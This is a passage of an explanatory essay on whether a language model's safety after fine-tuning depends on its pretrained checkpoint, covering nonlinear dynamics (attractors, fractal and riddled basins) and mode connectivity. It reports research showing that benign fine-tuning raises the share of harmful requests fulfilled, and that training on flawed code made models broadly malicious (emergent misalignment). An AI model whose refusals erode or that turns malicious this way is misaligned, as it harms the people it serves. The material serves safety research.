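# Basins of attraction in fine-tuning: does a model's safety depend on the pretrained checkpoint it starts from?

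## The question and the words needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Companies, researchers and hobbyists often train the finished model again on their own data, such as legal documents or computer code. This extra training can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and it weakens them more in some models than in others.

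One possible reason is where the training began. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training, and every fine-tuned model starts from one. In many physical systems, the end point depends on the starting point in an all-or-nothing way. Moving a marble's starting point an inch across a ridge, for example, can change which valley it comes to rest in. All the starting points that lead to one valley make up its basin of attraction. Researchers have not settled whether a language model's safety depends on its pretrained checkpoint in a similar way or comes out much the same from any checkpoint. Path dependence is the more general term for a model's final behaviour depending on the details of its training.

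The answer affects when developers should work on safety. If a model's safety depends on its pretrained checkpoint, that work belongs in pretraining, which is the most expensive stage to repeat. If it depends on later training instead, developers can make almost any capable model safe at the end.

### Training as movement

A neural network computes with a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, study one network with only four weights, which is small enough that they could map where training ended for about four million starting points. The open model in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) has a trillion weights. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a model's *d* weights specify a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and training moves the model through that space.

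Distance and direction in the space of a model's weights mean roughly what they mean in a room, though some intuitions fail. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that with billions of dimensions, two directions picked at random are practically at right angles. A flat picture of the space around a model therefore shows only a very thin slice of it.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For *N* examples, each with an input *x* and a desired output *y*, the loss of a network *f* with weights θ is the average error over the examples:

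L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y )

In a language model, the input is text and the desired output is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The error ℓ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The error is 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers speak of a loss landscape because every point in weight space has a loss, which can be pictured as its height.

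Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out the direction in which their average loss rises fastest (the gradient, ∇L), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η scales the step. Optimisers used in practice also keep a running memory of earlier gradients, but they too apply one rule repeatedly to its own output. That makes training a dynamical system in the mathematical sense, so "basin" is more than a metaphor here. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a single map from weights to weights, applied *T* times. The result depends on the starting weights and on random factors, such as the order of the examples and tiny irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. With all the random factors fixed, the final weights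 depend only on the starting weights.

### The stages

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using a common sequence of stages. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining then used 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the answers in 2.15 million example conversations. Direct preference optimisation then used 270,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score highly. The open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through all of these stages, and its developers released a checkpoint from each.

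Everything from supervised fine-tuning onward is post-training. Midtraining is harder to classify. Tice and colleagues generally count its data as pretraining data because it also consists of plain documents, but midtraining is only about the last tenth of the run. An experiment that changes only the midtraining data therefore tests a late and fairly small part of the training before post-training.

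Fine-tuning is the broadest of these terms. It covers any further training that starts from an existing checkpoint, including post-training and any training a customer does afterwards. Fine-tuning is called benign when its data contain no harmful content. Runs after post-training can be very short. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used only 43 updates to fine-tune models of up to 671 billion weights on 5,400 coding examples. They used LoRA, a popular method that uses relatively little compute because it freezes the checkpoint's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

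When one training stage ends and the next begins, the data change, and often the form of the loss does too. This changes the loss landscape, although the model's parameters stay the same. A pretrained checkpoint is therefore the final state of one dynamical system and the initial state of another. Asking which basin of attraction it is in means asking where the second system, fine-tuning, takes it.

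### How researchers measure safety

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. Peng and colleagues gave each model 80 harmful requests and searched the replies for stock refusal phrases. This method is fast but sometimes wrong. The search counted some replies from a pretrained model with no safety training as refusals because the model had repeated its instructions, which contained those phrases. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used 440 requests and had a second language model decide whether each reply gave real help. When they ran the same test five times on the same model, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, the scores differed enough that they could have changed a researcher's conclusion. Small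 differences between two models may therefore be due to chance.

Other researchers ask harmless questions and judge the character of the answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, asked a model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 sentence openings, had the model complete each one three times, and had a judge score the completions from 0 to 10. They chose unfinished sentences because a pretrained model can complete them as readily as a post-trained one, which makes the test unusually suitable for comparing models with different starting checkpoints. A second judge agreed only moderately with the first. Tice and colleagues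 did not use judges. Their models chose between two courses of action in 4,174 short scenarios, and the score is the share of misaligned choices.

These measures can give different results for the same model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models became broadly malicious in conversation, an effect known as emergent misalignment. But they typically still refused openly harmful requests. The same researchers also fine-tuned models to comply with such requests, and those models complied but showed no similar malice elsewhere. A claim that a checkpoint "stays safe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

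None of these scores is the loss that training minimises. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on general question-and-answer data with no safety-related questions. The loss neither rewarded nor penalised refusal, yet the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially. Even a developer who trains on examples of refusals lowers the loss on those examples and only hopes that the attack success rate will fall too.

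The two quantities also have different shapes over the same weight space. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models' weights in random directions and scored the models' written answers as right or wrong, safe or unsafe. As the weights moved farther, the scores stayed flat and then collapsed. When the tests used the model's probabilities instead of its finished answers, the surface was smooth, with no flat region or sudden drop. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and doesn't use the safety score, and two points with equal loss may differ widely in safety. So even if training has attractors, the models within one of them may not be equally safe.

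### Four ways to start somewhere else

"A different start" can mean at least four things, and experiments on one of them often appear as evidence about another.

The mildest change is a new seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In fine-tuning, a new seed reorders the data and, with LoRA, changes the random initial values of the added weights, so the run takes a different path from the same checkpoint. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their fine-tuning runs with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the resulting model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

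One can also keep every random choice fixed and change the checkpoint itself very slightly. Kwok and colleagues train a network up to some moment, copy it, add a small amount of noise to the copy, and then train both on the same batches in the same order. The noise can be as small as a change to a single weight, and any difference at the end must come from it. Of the four, this is the closest to the marble at the ridge and the cleanest test of whether training amplifies small differences in its starting point.

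The starting points may instead be earlier and later checkpoints from the same training run. Releases such as Instella-MoE let outsiders make this comparison by fine-tuning the model as it stood after pretraining, midtraining or any later stage. Betley and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned a pretrained model and its post-trained version on the same flawed code. These starting points differ in how much the model has learned as well as in position, and the two are hard to separate.

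The last meaning, a model that learned from different data, is what most people have in mind when they ask whether pretraining matters. Tice and colleagues trained four models that differ only in what their training documents contained about AI. For two of them, the difference was an addition of about one per cent to the data. Such experiments are rare because each run took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. A variant that needs less computing changes only the midtraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave models different documents about the principles they should follow, then put them through identical fine-tuning, and found that the models could end up with different values.

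A result for different seeds need not hold for slightly altered copies of a checkpoint or for models pretrained on different data. Suppose that weight space had two wide basins. All seeds and all slightly altered copies of one checkpoint might then end in the same basin, while a model pretrained on other data ended in the other. An experimenter who had tried only seeds would wrongly conclude that the starting point is irrelevant. The opposite error is also possible. If small random differences between runs scattered the results widely, a comparison of two pretraining datasets with one run each could show a large difference that the data did not cause.

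Comparisons between different companies' released models are even harder to interpret. A Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba differ in pretraining data, design, post-training, and often size. If one loses its refusals faster than the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Three meanings of "basin", and three views

The word "basin" has three meanings in this research. Ly and Gong use "basin of attraction" for the set of starting weights from which training ends in a given attractor, which is a set of states that the system approaches and then stays in. A "low-loss basin" is a region of weights where the loss rises little along a straight line from one trained model to another. Peng and colleagues use "safety basin" for the region around an aligned model's weights where random changes barely affect its measured safety.

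Of the three terms, only "basin of attraction" describes how training moves the weights. The other two describe the shape of a surface. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, defines the safety basin as the connected region around the aligned weights in which the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold. Fine-tuning can move a model out of such a region even from the middle of a wide one, because it does not move the weights in random directions. Showing that a safety basin exists therefore does not show that training leads back to it.

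Three views of the main question compete.

Tice and colleagues argue that a model's safety depends on its pretraining. In their view, pretraining leaves a model with an "alignment prior", a tendency to behave well or badly as an assistant, which later training weakens but does not erase.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues the opposite, that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and post-training matters much more. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which the effects of midtraining on stories about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after reasoning training.

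The remaining view is that tiny accidents determine whether a fine-tuned model is safe. It draws on Ly and Gong, who argue that starting points with different outcomes can be so finely mixed that knowing the start more precisely hardly helps predict the outcome. They studied networks far smaller than current language models and did not measure safety, so applying their result to the safety of language models is an extrapolation.

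## Attractors and basins of attraction in nonlinear dynamics

The idea that starting points with different outcomes can be finely mixed together comes from nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems whose response is not proportional to the forces on them. The field has exact definitions of "attractor" and "basin", and a way to measure how much knowing the starting point more precisely improves a prediction of the outcome.

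### One marble, two valleys

The state of a dynamical system is a list of numbers. A map is a rule that changes this state in discrete steps, as gradient descent does. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) compares gradient descent to an overdamped marble, which slides down a landscape through a fluid so thick that it never builds up speed.

A landscape with two possible endings needs only one weight, x. Let the loss be

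L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4

The loss is zero at x = −1 and x = +1, the floors of two valleys, and the hill between them peaks at x = 0. The slope is x³ − x, so each step of gradient descent is

x ← x − η(x³ − x)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, a marble that starts at +0.01, just to the right of the hilltop, moves only to 0.011 on the first step because the ground there is nearly flat. It passes 0.5 on the 43rd step and comes within 0.01 of +1 on the 66th. A marble that starts at −0.01 follows the mirror-image path and ends at −1, so a difference of 0.02 in starting position becomes a difference of 2 at the end.

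A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. This map has three, at −1, 0 and +1. Close to +1 or −1, each step removes about a fifth of the remaining distance, so these fixed points are stable. Close to 0, each step increases the distance by about 10%, so this fixed point is unstable. A state exactly at 0 stays there, but even a tiny displacement grows until the state approaches +1 or −1, depending on its direction.

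The two stable points are attractors. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, define an attractor as a closed and bounded set of states with four properties. A state inside the set stays inside. All states in some region around the set approach it. No smaller part of the set meets these first two conditions. States that start close enough to the set remain close. An attractor can be a single point, a cycle, or an infinitely detailed set in which the state moves without ever repeating itself. Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, uses a looser definition from the mathematician John Milnor, which requires only that a positive fraction of all starting states end up in the set, even if some states right next to it do not. The two definitions agree for the marble, but riddled basins require the looser one.

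An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A point lies on the basin boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains points from more than one basin. Here the hilltop is the boundary between the valleys.

With η = 0.1, the basin of +1 excludes some positive numbers. At x = 3.5 the slope is about 39, so the first step carries the marble past +1 and across zero to −0.44, and it then slides to −1. With η = 0.01, the same start leads to +1. Basins therefore depend on the update rule as well as the landscape, and a plot of the loss alone is not enough to predict where training will end.

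Momentum also changes the basins. Sommerer studies a similar double well with a marble that has weight and only a little friction, so its state consists of both position and velocity. A marble released just to the right of the hilltop settles in the right valley. One released from higher up the right-hand slope has enough energy to cross the hill once and settles on the left, and one released from higher still crosses twice and settles on the right. The basins form alternating bands, but the edge of each band is a smooth curve.

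### Tilting the landscape

Now add a constant push by giving the loss an extra term, cx. The update becomes

x ← x − η(x³ − x + c)

A negative c tilts the landscape down to the right. At c = −0.3, the floor of the left valley has moved from −1 to about −0.79, the hilltop from 0 to about −0.34, and the floor of the right valley from +1 to about 1.13. A marble that starts below −0.34 still ends in the left valley, and one that starts above −0.34 ends at 1.13. (Here and below, we assume the marble starts near enough to the valleys that it does not leap across.) A marble that starts at −0.01 now rolls right instead of left, but one that starts at −0.5 still rolls left.

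As the tilt increases, the left valley floor and the hilltop move toward each other until they meet at x = −1/√3 (about −0.58), when |c| reaches 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). This value of |c| equals the steepest slope the marble has to climb to leave the left valley. A stronger push exceeds the slope everywhere along the way, so the left valley disappears and the marble ends up in the same place from every start, at about x = 1.16 when c = −0.4. Mathematicians call a change in the number or stability of attractors a bifurcation.

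The starting point matters only while the push is weak enough. An experimenter who tilted this landscape by −0.4 would reach the same end state from every starting point and might conclude that the landscape had always had only one valley. If fine-tuning works at all like this, two checkpoints could end up far apart after light fine-tuning and alike after heavy fine-tuning without the two results contradicting each other.

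How long the push lasts also matters. Just beyond the critical tilt, the push barely exceeds the opposing slope, so the marble moves slowly. With c = −0.4 and η = 0.1, it takes about 190 steps to travel from −1 to +1 and spends most of them near −0.58. Someone who stopped the run after 100 steps would find it almost motionless at about −0.55 and could mistake that for a valley floor. If the tilt ends after 150 steps, the marble is still to the left of 0 and rolls back to −1, but if the tilt ends after 200 steps, it stays on the right.

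### Fractal boundaries

Sommerer adds a regular back-and-forth force to the marble with weight. At the strength and frequency he chose, the marble ends up in one of the two valleys and keeps moving there forever without repeating itself. The motion is chaotic, so two marbles that start almost together in the same valley separate exponentially fast, until knowing the position of one no longer helps to locate the other. Each valley now contains a strange attractor, which has infinitely fine detail.

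The boundary between the two basins also changes, becoming a fractal, a shape that shows further structure at every magnification. Aguirre and colleagues explain how this happens with a rectangle of starting states. Suppose that one cycle of the force stretches the rectangle and folds it into an S, so that parts of the S stick out to the left and right of where the rectangle was. Divide the original rectangle into seven vertical stripes. The first and fifth leave it on the left and go to the left attractor, while the third and seventh leave it on the right and go to the right attractor. The other three remain inside. The next cycle stretches and folds these three in the same way, and each splits into seven thinner stripes, of which four leave and three remain. After *n* cycles, 3ⁿ stripes remain inside, with stripes of both basins between them. The boundary is what remains after infinitely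 many cycles. It has no area, but the two basins alternate at every scale near it.

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that such boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Valle, Wagemakers and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed 5,511 basin pictures for a marble with weight in the landscape x⁴/4 − x²/2, which is L(x) lowered by a constant. They kept the friction the same and varied only the strength and frequency of the force. Some boundaries were almost smooth lines, while others filled nearly the whole picture.

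The best-known practical case is a ship rolling in waves, which J. M. T. Thompson and M. S. Soliman studied around 1990. The ship's state is its angle of roll and how fast that angle is changing. The upright position is the only valley, and the ship capsizes if it rolls past a certain angle, the equivalent of a hilltop. The states from which it stays upright form a safe basin. In calm water this basin has a smooth edge. As the waves grow, the edge becomes fractal, and thin fingers of the capsize basin reach into states that used to be safe, a process that Soliman and Thompson called erosion. An undisturbed ship can still roll steadily in such waves, so a test of its steady motion would not detect the erosion. In still higher waves no start is safe, just as no start stays on the left under a strong tilt. In *The Transient Capsize Diagram*, Rainey and Thompson (1990) proposed that stability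 rules for particularly critical vessels could be based on a chart of capsizes that happen before the rolling has settled.

### How much a more exact start helps

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced a number that measures how much a fractal boundary harms prediction. Choose two starting states at random, a small distance ε apart, and follow both until each has reached an attractor. Repeat this many times. The share of pairs that end in different attractors is f(ε), the chance that an error of size ε in the start leads to a wrong forecast of the end. Then repeat the whole procedure with smaller values of ε. For small ε, the results follow a power law:

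f(ε) ~ ε^φ

The power φ is the uncertainty exponent. It equals 1 when the basin boundary is smooth, so halving the uncertainty in the starting point halves the chance of predicting the wrong attractor. When the boundary is fractal, φ is below 1, and halving that chance requires reducing the uncertainty by a factor of 2^(1/φ).

A simple fractal, the Cantor set, shows where such an exponent comes from. It is what remains of a line of length 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. Suppose this set is the boundary between two basins. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, each 1/3ⁿ long, which together cover (2/3)ⁿ of the line. If the starting point is known to within about 1/3ⁿ, the outcome is uncertain roughly on those pieces. Knowing the starting point three times more precisely corresponds to one more round, so the uncertain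 share falls to two thirds of its previous value, whereas with a smooth boundary it would fall to one third. The exponent is 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.37, the value that *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) gives for this boundary.

By the same reasoning, φ = D − d, where *D* is the dimension of the space and *d* is the fractal dimension of the boundary, which measures how much of the space the boundary fills. A smooth curve in a plane has d = 1, so φ = 1. If the curve is so convoluted that it almost fills the plane, *d* is close to 2 and φ is close to 0.

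Measured exponents vary widely. Sommerer found 0.85 for the marble with a back-and-forth force. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several attractors, includes the map on which Grebogi and colleagues tried out their method. The map's basin boundary has dimension 1.8 in a plane, so φ is 0.2. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports an exponent of about 0.18 for a mathematical model of connected nerve cells. With that exponent, reducing uncertainty about the final state tenfold requires knowing the starting state about 400,000 times more precisely.

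| Uncertainty exponent φ | Example | Gain in precision that halves the chance of a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any smooth boundary | 2 times |
| 0.85 | Marble with a back-and-forth force | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | For illustration | 4 times |
| 0.37 | Cantor-set boundary | 6.5 times |
| 0.2 | Map with two attractors | 32 times |
| 0.18 | Coupled model neurons | about 50 times |

Very low exponents are hard to measure. In their most convoluted example picture, Valle and colleagues found a boundary dimension of 1.98, which implies an exponent of 0.02. Their standard method had an error of about 0.01, and their pictures were only a thousand points wide, so an exponent this small is barely distinguishable from zero.

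The exponent also omits the size of f, giving only the rate at which f falls, so two systems with φ = 0.2 could have very different chances of a wrong forecast at the precision a forecaster can achieve. It does not depend on the number of possible outcomes either. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) therefore adds a second measure, basin entropy, which accounts for both the boundary and the number of attractors.

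The number of outcomes matters most when three or more basins share a single boundary, which is called the Wada property. Every point on a Wada boundary touches at least three basins, whereas three countries on an ordinary map meet only at isolated points. Wagemakers gives the example of a pendulum with friction and a regular push, which has three such basins. Near the boundary, the smallest disturbance can send the pendulum to any of the three attractors. In *Deep Learning-based Analysis of Basins of Attraction*, Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2024) test for the property by merging two basins, which leaves a Wada boundary unchanged but would remove an ordinary border between them.

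### Riddled basins

All the boundaries so far are thin, meaning that they have no area. A start chosen at random therefore almost certainly lies inside a disc that belongs entirely to one basin. The disc may be tiny, but anyone who knows the start precisely enough to place it inside the disc can predict the outcome with certainty. Ly and Gong call such boundaries "skinny" fractals and note that the boundary between workable and unworkable training settings in neural networks appears to be of this kind.

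In a riddled basin, every disc around every point, however small, contains a positive share of points that lead to another attractor. Mathematicians call two basins intermingled if each riddles the other. Sommerer illustrates riddling with rain on a continent. Ordinarily, a drop that falls near the Atlantic coast runs into the Atlantic, and the outcome is uncertain only near the watershed. If the continent's drainage basins were riddled, water spilled anywhere along the Atlantic coast would have some chance of reaching the Pacific.

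Whether a set with a riddled basin counts as an attractor depends on the definition. The stricter definition requires an attractor to capture a whole region around itself, and such a set doesn't, because some states arbitrarily close to it escape. It satisfies Milnor's definition because it captures a positive fraction of all starting states.

The discovery began when the mathematician James Alexander noticed that two attractors in a computer picture seemed to cross, which separate attractors should not do. In 1992 he, Yorke, You and Kan proved that the basins in his example were riddled. According to Sommerer, the result caused an uproar at a weekly seminar in Maryland. The example was an artificial map of the complex plane that lacked a kind of smoothness, and sceptics suspected that nothing similar could happen under the smooth laws of mechanics.

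Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott answered them in 1993 with the forced double well. They let the marble also move sideways, in a direction y, over a smooth landscape symmetric about the line y = 0. The sideways forces cancel on that line, so a marble that starts there with no sideways speed never leaves it. It moves exactly as in the earlier example, with one chaotic attractor in each valley. These are still the only two attractors for marbles that start elsewhere, but their basins are now intermingled.

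*The occurrence of riddled basins and blowout bifurcations* (2021) sets out general conditions for riddling. In outline, there are four:

1. The space of states contains an invariant surface, one that a state on it never leaves. Symmetry often provides such a surface, as it does for the marble on the line.
2. The motion on this surface has a chaotic attractor.
3. States just off the surface approach it on average, but near certain exceptional orbits within the attractor they move away.
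4. Another attractor exists elsewhere, where the escaping states can end.

The third condition produces the holes. A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many repeating orbits, all unstable, and typical motion occasionally passes close to each of them. Near an orbit that repels states sideways, a thin wedge of starting states escapes to the other attractor. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009), a study of an ecological model, describes these wedges as tongues anchored at the repelling orbits. Any state that later moves into a wedge also escapes, so every wedge has copies at all the places from which the motion leads into it. Because the motion is chaotic, those places lie everywhere along the attractor, and the copies perforate the whole basin. Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996) showed that riddling begins when the first of the repeating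 orbits, usually a short one, starts to repel states sideways.

In Sommerer's system, sideways distances from the surface shrink at an average rate of 0.012 per unit of time, far more slowly than distances along it grow (0.135). Changing one number in the landscape from 0.098 to 0.100 was enough to make sideways distances grow instead, at an average rate of 0.004, so the two sets stopped being attractors. The marble then stayed close to the surface for long periods between sudden bursts away from it, some of which took it into a different valley.

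In the riddled case he measured an uncertainty exponent of around 0.01. At that value, specifying the starting point ten billion times more precisely would reduce the chance of a wrong forecast by only 20 to 25 per cent, and halving it would take a factor of about 10³⁰. Some works, such as *Basin entropy* (2016), give the exponent of a riddled basin as exactly zero, but the definition does not require that. Every disc must contain some points of another basin, but their share may shrink as the disc does, which allows a small positive exponent. A low exponent is evidence of riddling but not proof, because a very convoluted thin boundary can give the same number at every scale a computer can reach. Researchers therefore also check the four conditions.

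Noise makes the outcome even less certain. A marble that has almost settled on the surface is never far from a hole, and random jolts will eventually knock it into one. As Sommerer points out, the system then switches repeatedly between its two "attractors", though the time between switches may be longer than any experiment.

Opinions differ on how often riddling occurs. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) says that riddled basins do not usually appear in practice, because most systems have no smooth invariant surface. Sommerer agrees that they are much rarer than chaos, but he expects them wherever a design has symmetry. For example, if two identical, connected electronic circuits are in the same state, they remain so, and these matching states form an invariant surface. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory built such a circuit and found riddled basins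 in it. Neural networks also have many symmetries, since swapping two neurons in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged. These symmetries led Ly and Gong to look for riddling in neural networks.

### Chaos and riddling

Chaos and riddling both magnify small differences. Chaos makes the marble's path hard to predict for long. In the forced double well without sideways motion, an error in the eighth decimal place grows to the width of a valley within about 50 swings, and computing with twenty decimal places extends the forecast only to about 120 swings. We can still predict which valley the marble will be in, because it never leaves its valley once it has reached an attractor. With riddling, even the marble's destination is hard to predict, and this is true for every start in the basin.

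If a chaotic system has only one attractor, its destination is certain because every starting point leads there. The destination can be hard to predict even when the system eventually comes to rest. In the map that Grebogi and colleagues used, both attractors are fixed points, but the boundary between their basins has an exponent of only 0.2.

Chaos and riddling need separate tests. To detect chaos, one starts two copies of a system close together and measures how fast they separate. That measurement alone doesn't show whether the copies are in different basins, since both may be moving around the same attractor. To detect riddling, one sorts the outcomes into distinct kinds, measures how often neighbouring starting points lead to different kinds, and checks whether that fraction stays almost the same as the points move closer together.

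## Low-loss regions of neural networks and the barriers between them

Sorting starting points by where training takes them requires an enormous number of runs, which was feasible for Ly and Gong's four-weight network but is not for a language model. Researchers who study larger networks usually take a few trained models instead and measure how the loss changes along a path between their weights.

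### The loss barrier

Two networks of the same design have matching lists of weights, so one can blend them weight by weight. If the weights are θ_A and θ_B, the blend is

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. Each point on the line is a complete network with its own loss. The loss barrier is the most by which that loss exceeds the same blend of the two end losses:

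barrier(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − ( α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B) ) ]

Suppose A has a loss of 0.20, B has 0.24, and the network halfway between them has 0.90. The blended end loss at the halfway point is the average of A's and B's losses, 0.22, so the excess is 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68. This is the barrier, provided no other point on the line has a larger excess. Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) found in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* that the peak is near the midpoint in practice, so they measured only there.

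Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. This is called linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with a low loss. The cutoff for "close to zero" is a matter of convention. Paul and colleagues, who tracked the share of wrong answers, treated a barrier of less than 2% as zero.

The barrier between the two floors of the marble's double valley is 0.25, the height of the hill at x = 0. The marble has only one coordinate, so it must cross that hill to change valleys, but a network with millions of weights may be able to go around a barrier between two low-loss regions.

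### Curved paths, then straight ones

In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues and, separately, Timur Garipov and colleagues found such detours. Many researchers had pictured trained networks as lying in isolated valleys. The two groups took pairs of image classifiers that had started from different random weights, for which the straight line usually crosses a high barrier. As Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, recount, Draxler's group started from the straight line and repeatedly bent it towards lower loss, while Garipov's group fitted simple curves or chains of straight segments. The simplest curve has one adjustable point, θ_M:

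φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_A + 2t(1 − t) θ_M + t² θ_B

The two ends of the curve stay fixed, and gradient descent moves θ_M until the total loss along the curve is low. Both groups found paths on which the loss hardly rose, so the valleys that had looked separate were parts of one winding low-loss region. Networks joined by such a path are called mode-connected, whether or not the path is straight.

In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested when a straight low-loss path connects two trained networks. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different seeds, a branching design that Kwok and colleagues' noise experiments also use. Copies made at the very beginning usually ended up with a barrier between them, while copies made after a short period of shared training ended up linearly connected. So for these image classifiers, the early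 steps determined which low-loss region a run would end in, regardless of the order of the later data.

Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning in the same year. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained image model separately and found that the resulting models were linearly connected. Networks trained from scratch had barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. This suggests that pretraining brings a model into a low-loss basin and fine-tuning leaves it there. The result fits the view that the checkpoint decides the outcome, but the experiments were on image recognition and measured loss and accuracy, not safety.

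### Neuron reordering

Some barriers come only from the order in which a network's neurons are listed. For example, suppose a network has two neurons. Each multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results. If the first neuron's weights are 1 and 1 and the second's are −1 and −1, an input of 3 gives 3 and an input of −3 gives −3, so the network returns its input. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output. But halfway between the original and the swapped network, all four weights are zero and the output is zero for every input, so there is a barrier between the two networks even though they compute the same function.

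Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order explain the barriers between independently trained networks, and that the right reordering would remove these barriers. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then wrote algorithms that match similar neurons in two networks. In 2022, they reported that after this matching, they found straight paths with no barrier between independently trained image classifiers.

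According to Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, that success held only for networks that used one particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work relaxed the normalisation requirement. In their own experiments with a standard image classifier, large barriers remained after reordering at both normal and double width.

Aligning two transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, takes more than reordering their neurons. A transformer's layers pass along a long list of numbers, and one can rotate the coordinate axes of that list without changing the output by adjusting the weights on either side to compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched over these rotations and the order of neurons and attention heads. They trained two small models in the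 style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from different random weights, and did the same with transformers that classify images.

| How they matched the two models | Barrier, small GPT-2 models | Barrier, image transformers (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| Learned reordering only | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Learned reordering and rotation | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, a barrier of 4.35 means that the blended language model typically gave the right next token about one 77th of the probability that the originals gave it. A barrier of 0.41 means it gave about two thirds of the originals' probability. Most of the barrier between the two models was therefore an artefact of how their weights were arranged. The rest may be real, or there may be a better arrangement that the search did not find. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts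 Architectures* (2025) extends the approach to models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It matches up the experts first and then finds linear connectivity in a wide range of such designs.

This problem mostly doesn't affect fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint. They start with the same arrangement of neurons and move only a short way from it, so a barrier between them is harder to attribute to differences in that arrangement.

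### BERT models that fell into groups

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers of that kind in a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that people mostly fine-tuned to classify text. Every fine-tuning run started from the same pretrained checkpoint, and runs on the same task differed only in the random seed. The seed set the order of the examples and, in two of the three tasks, the starting values of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

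The tasks were these:

- Inference (the MNLI dataset, 100 runs): does a second sentence follow from the first?
- Paraphrase (QQP, 100 runs): do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
- Grammar (CoLA, 48 runs): is an English sentence acceptable?

Each task also had a challenge set, which a model can fail while doing well on ordinary test questions. The inference set was HANS, whose sentence pairs test whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will accept it. The paraphrase set was PAWS-QQP, in which changes of word order can change the meaning, and the grammar set contained sentences from linguistics papers that were not sources for the training data.

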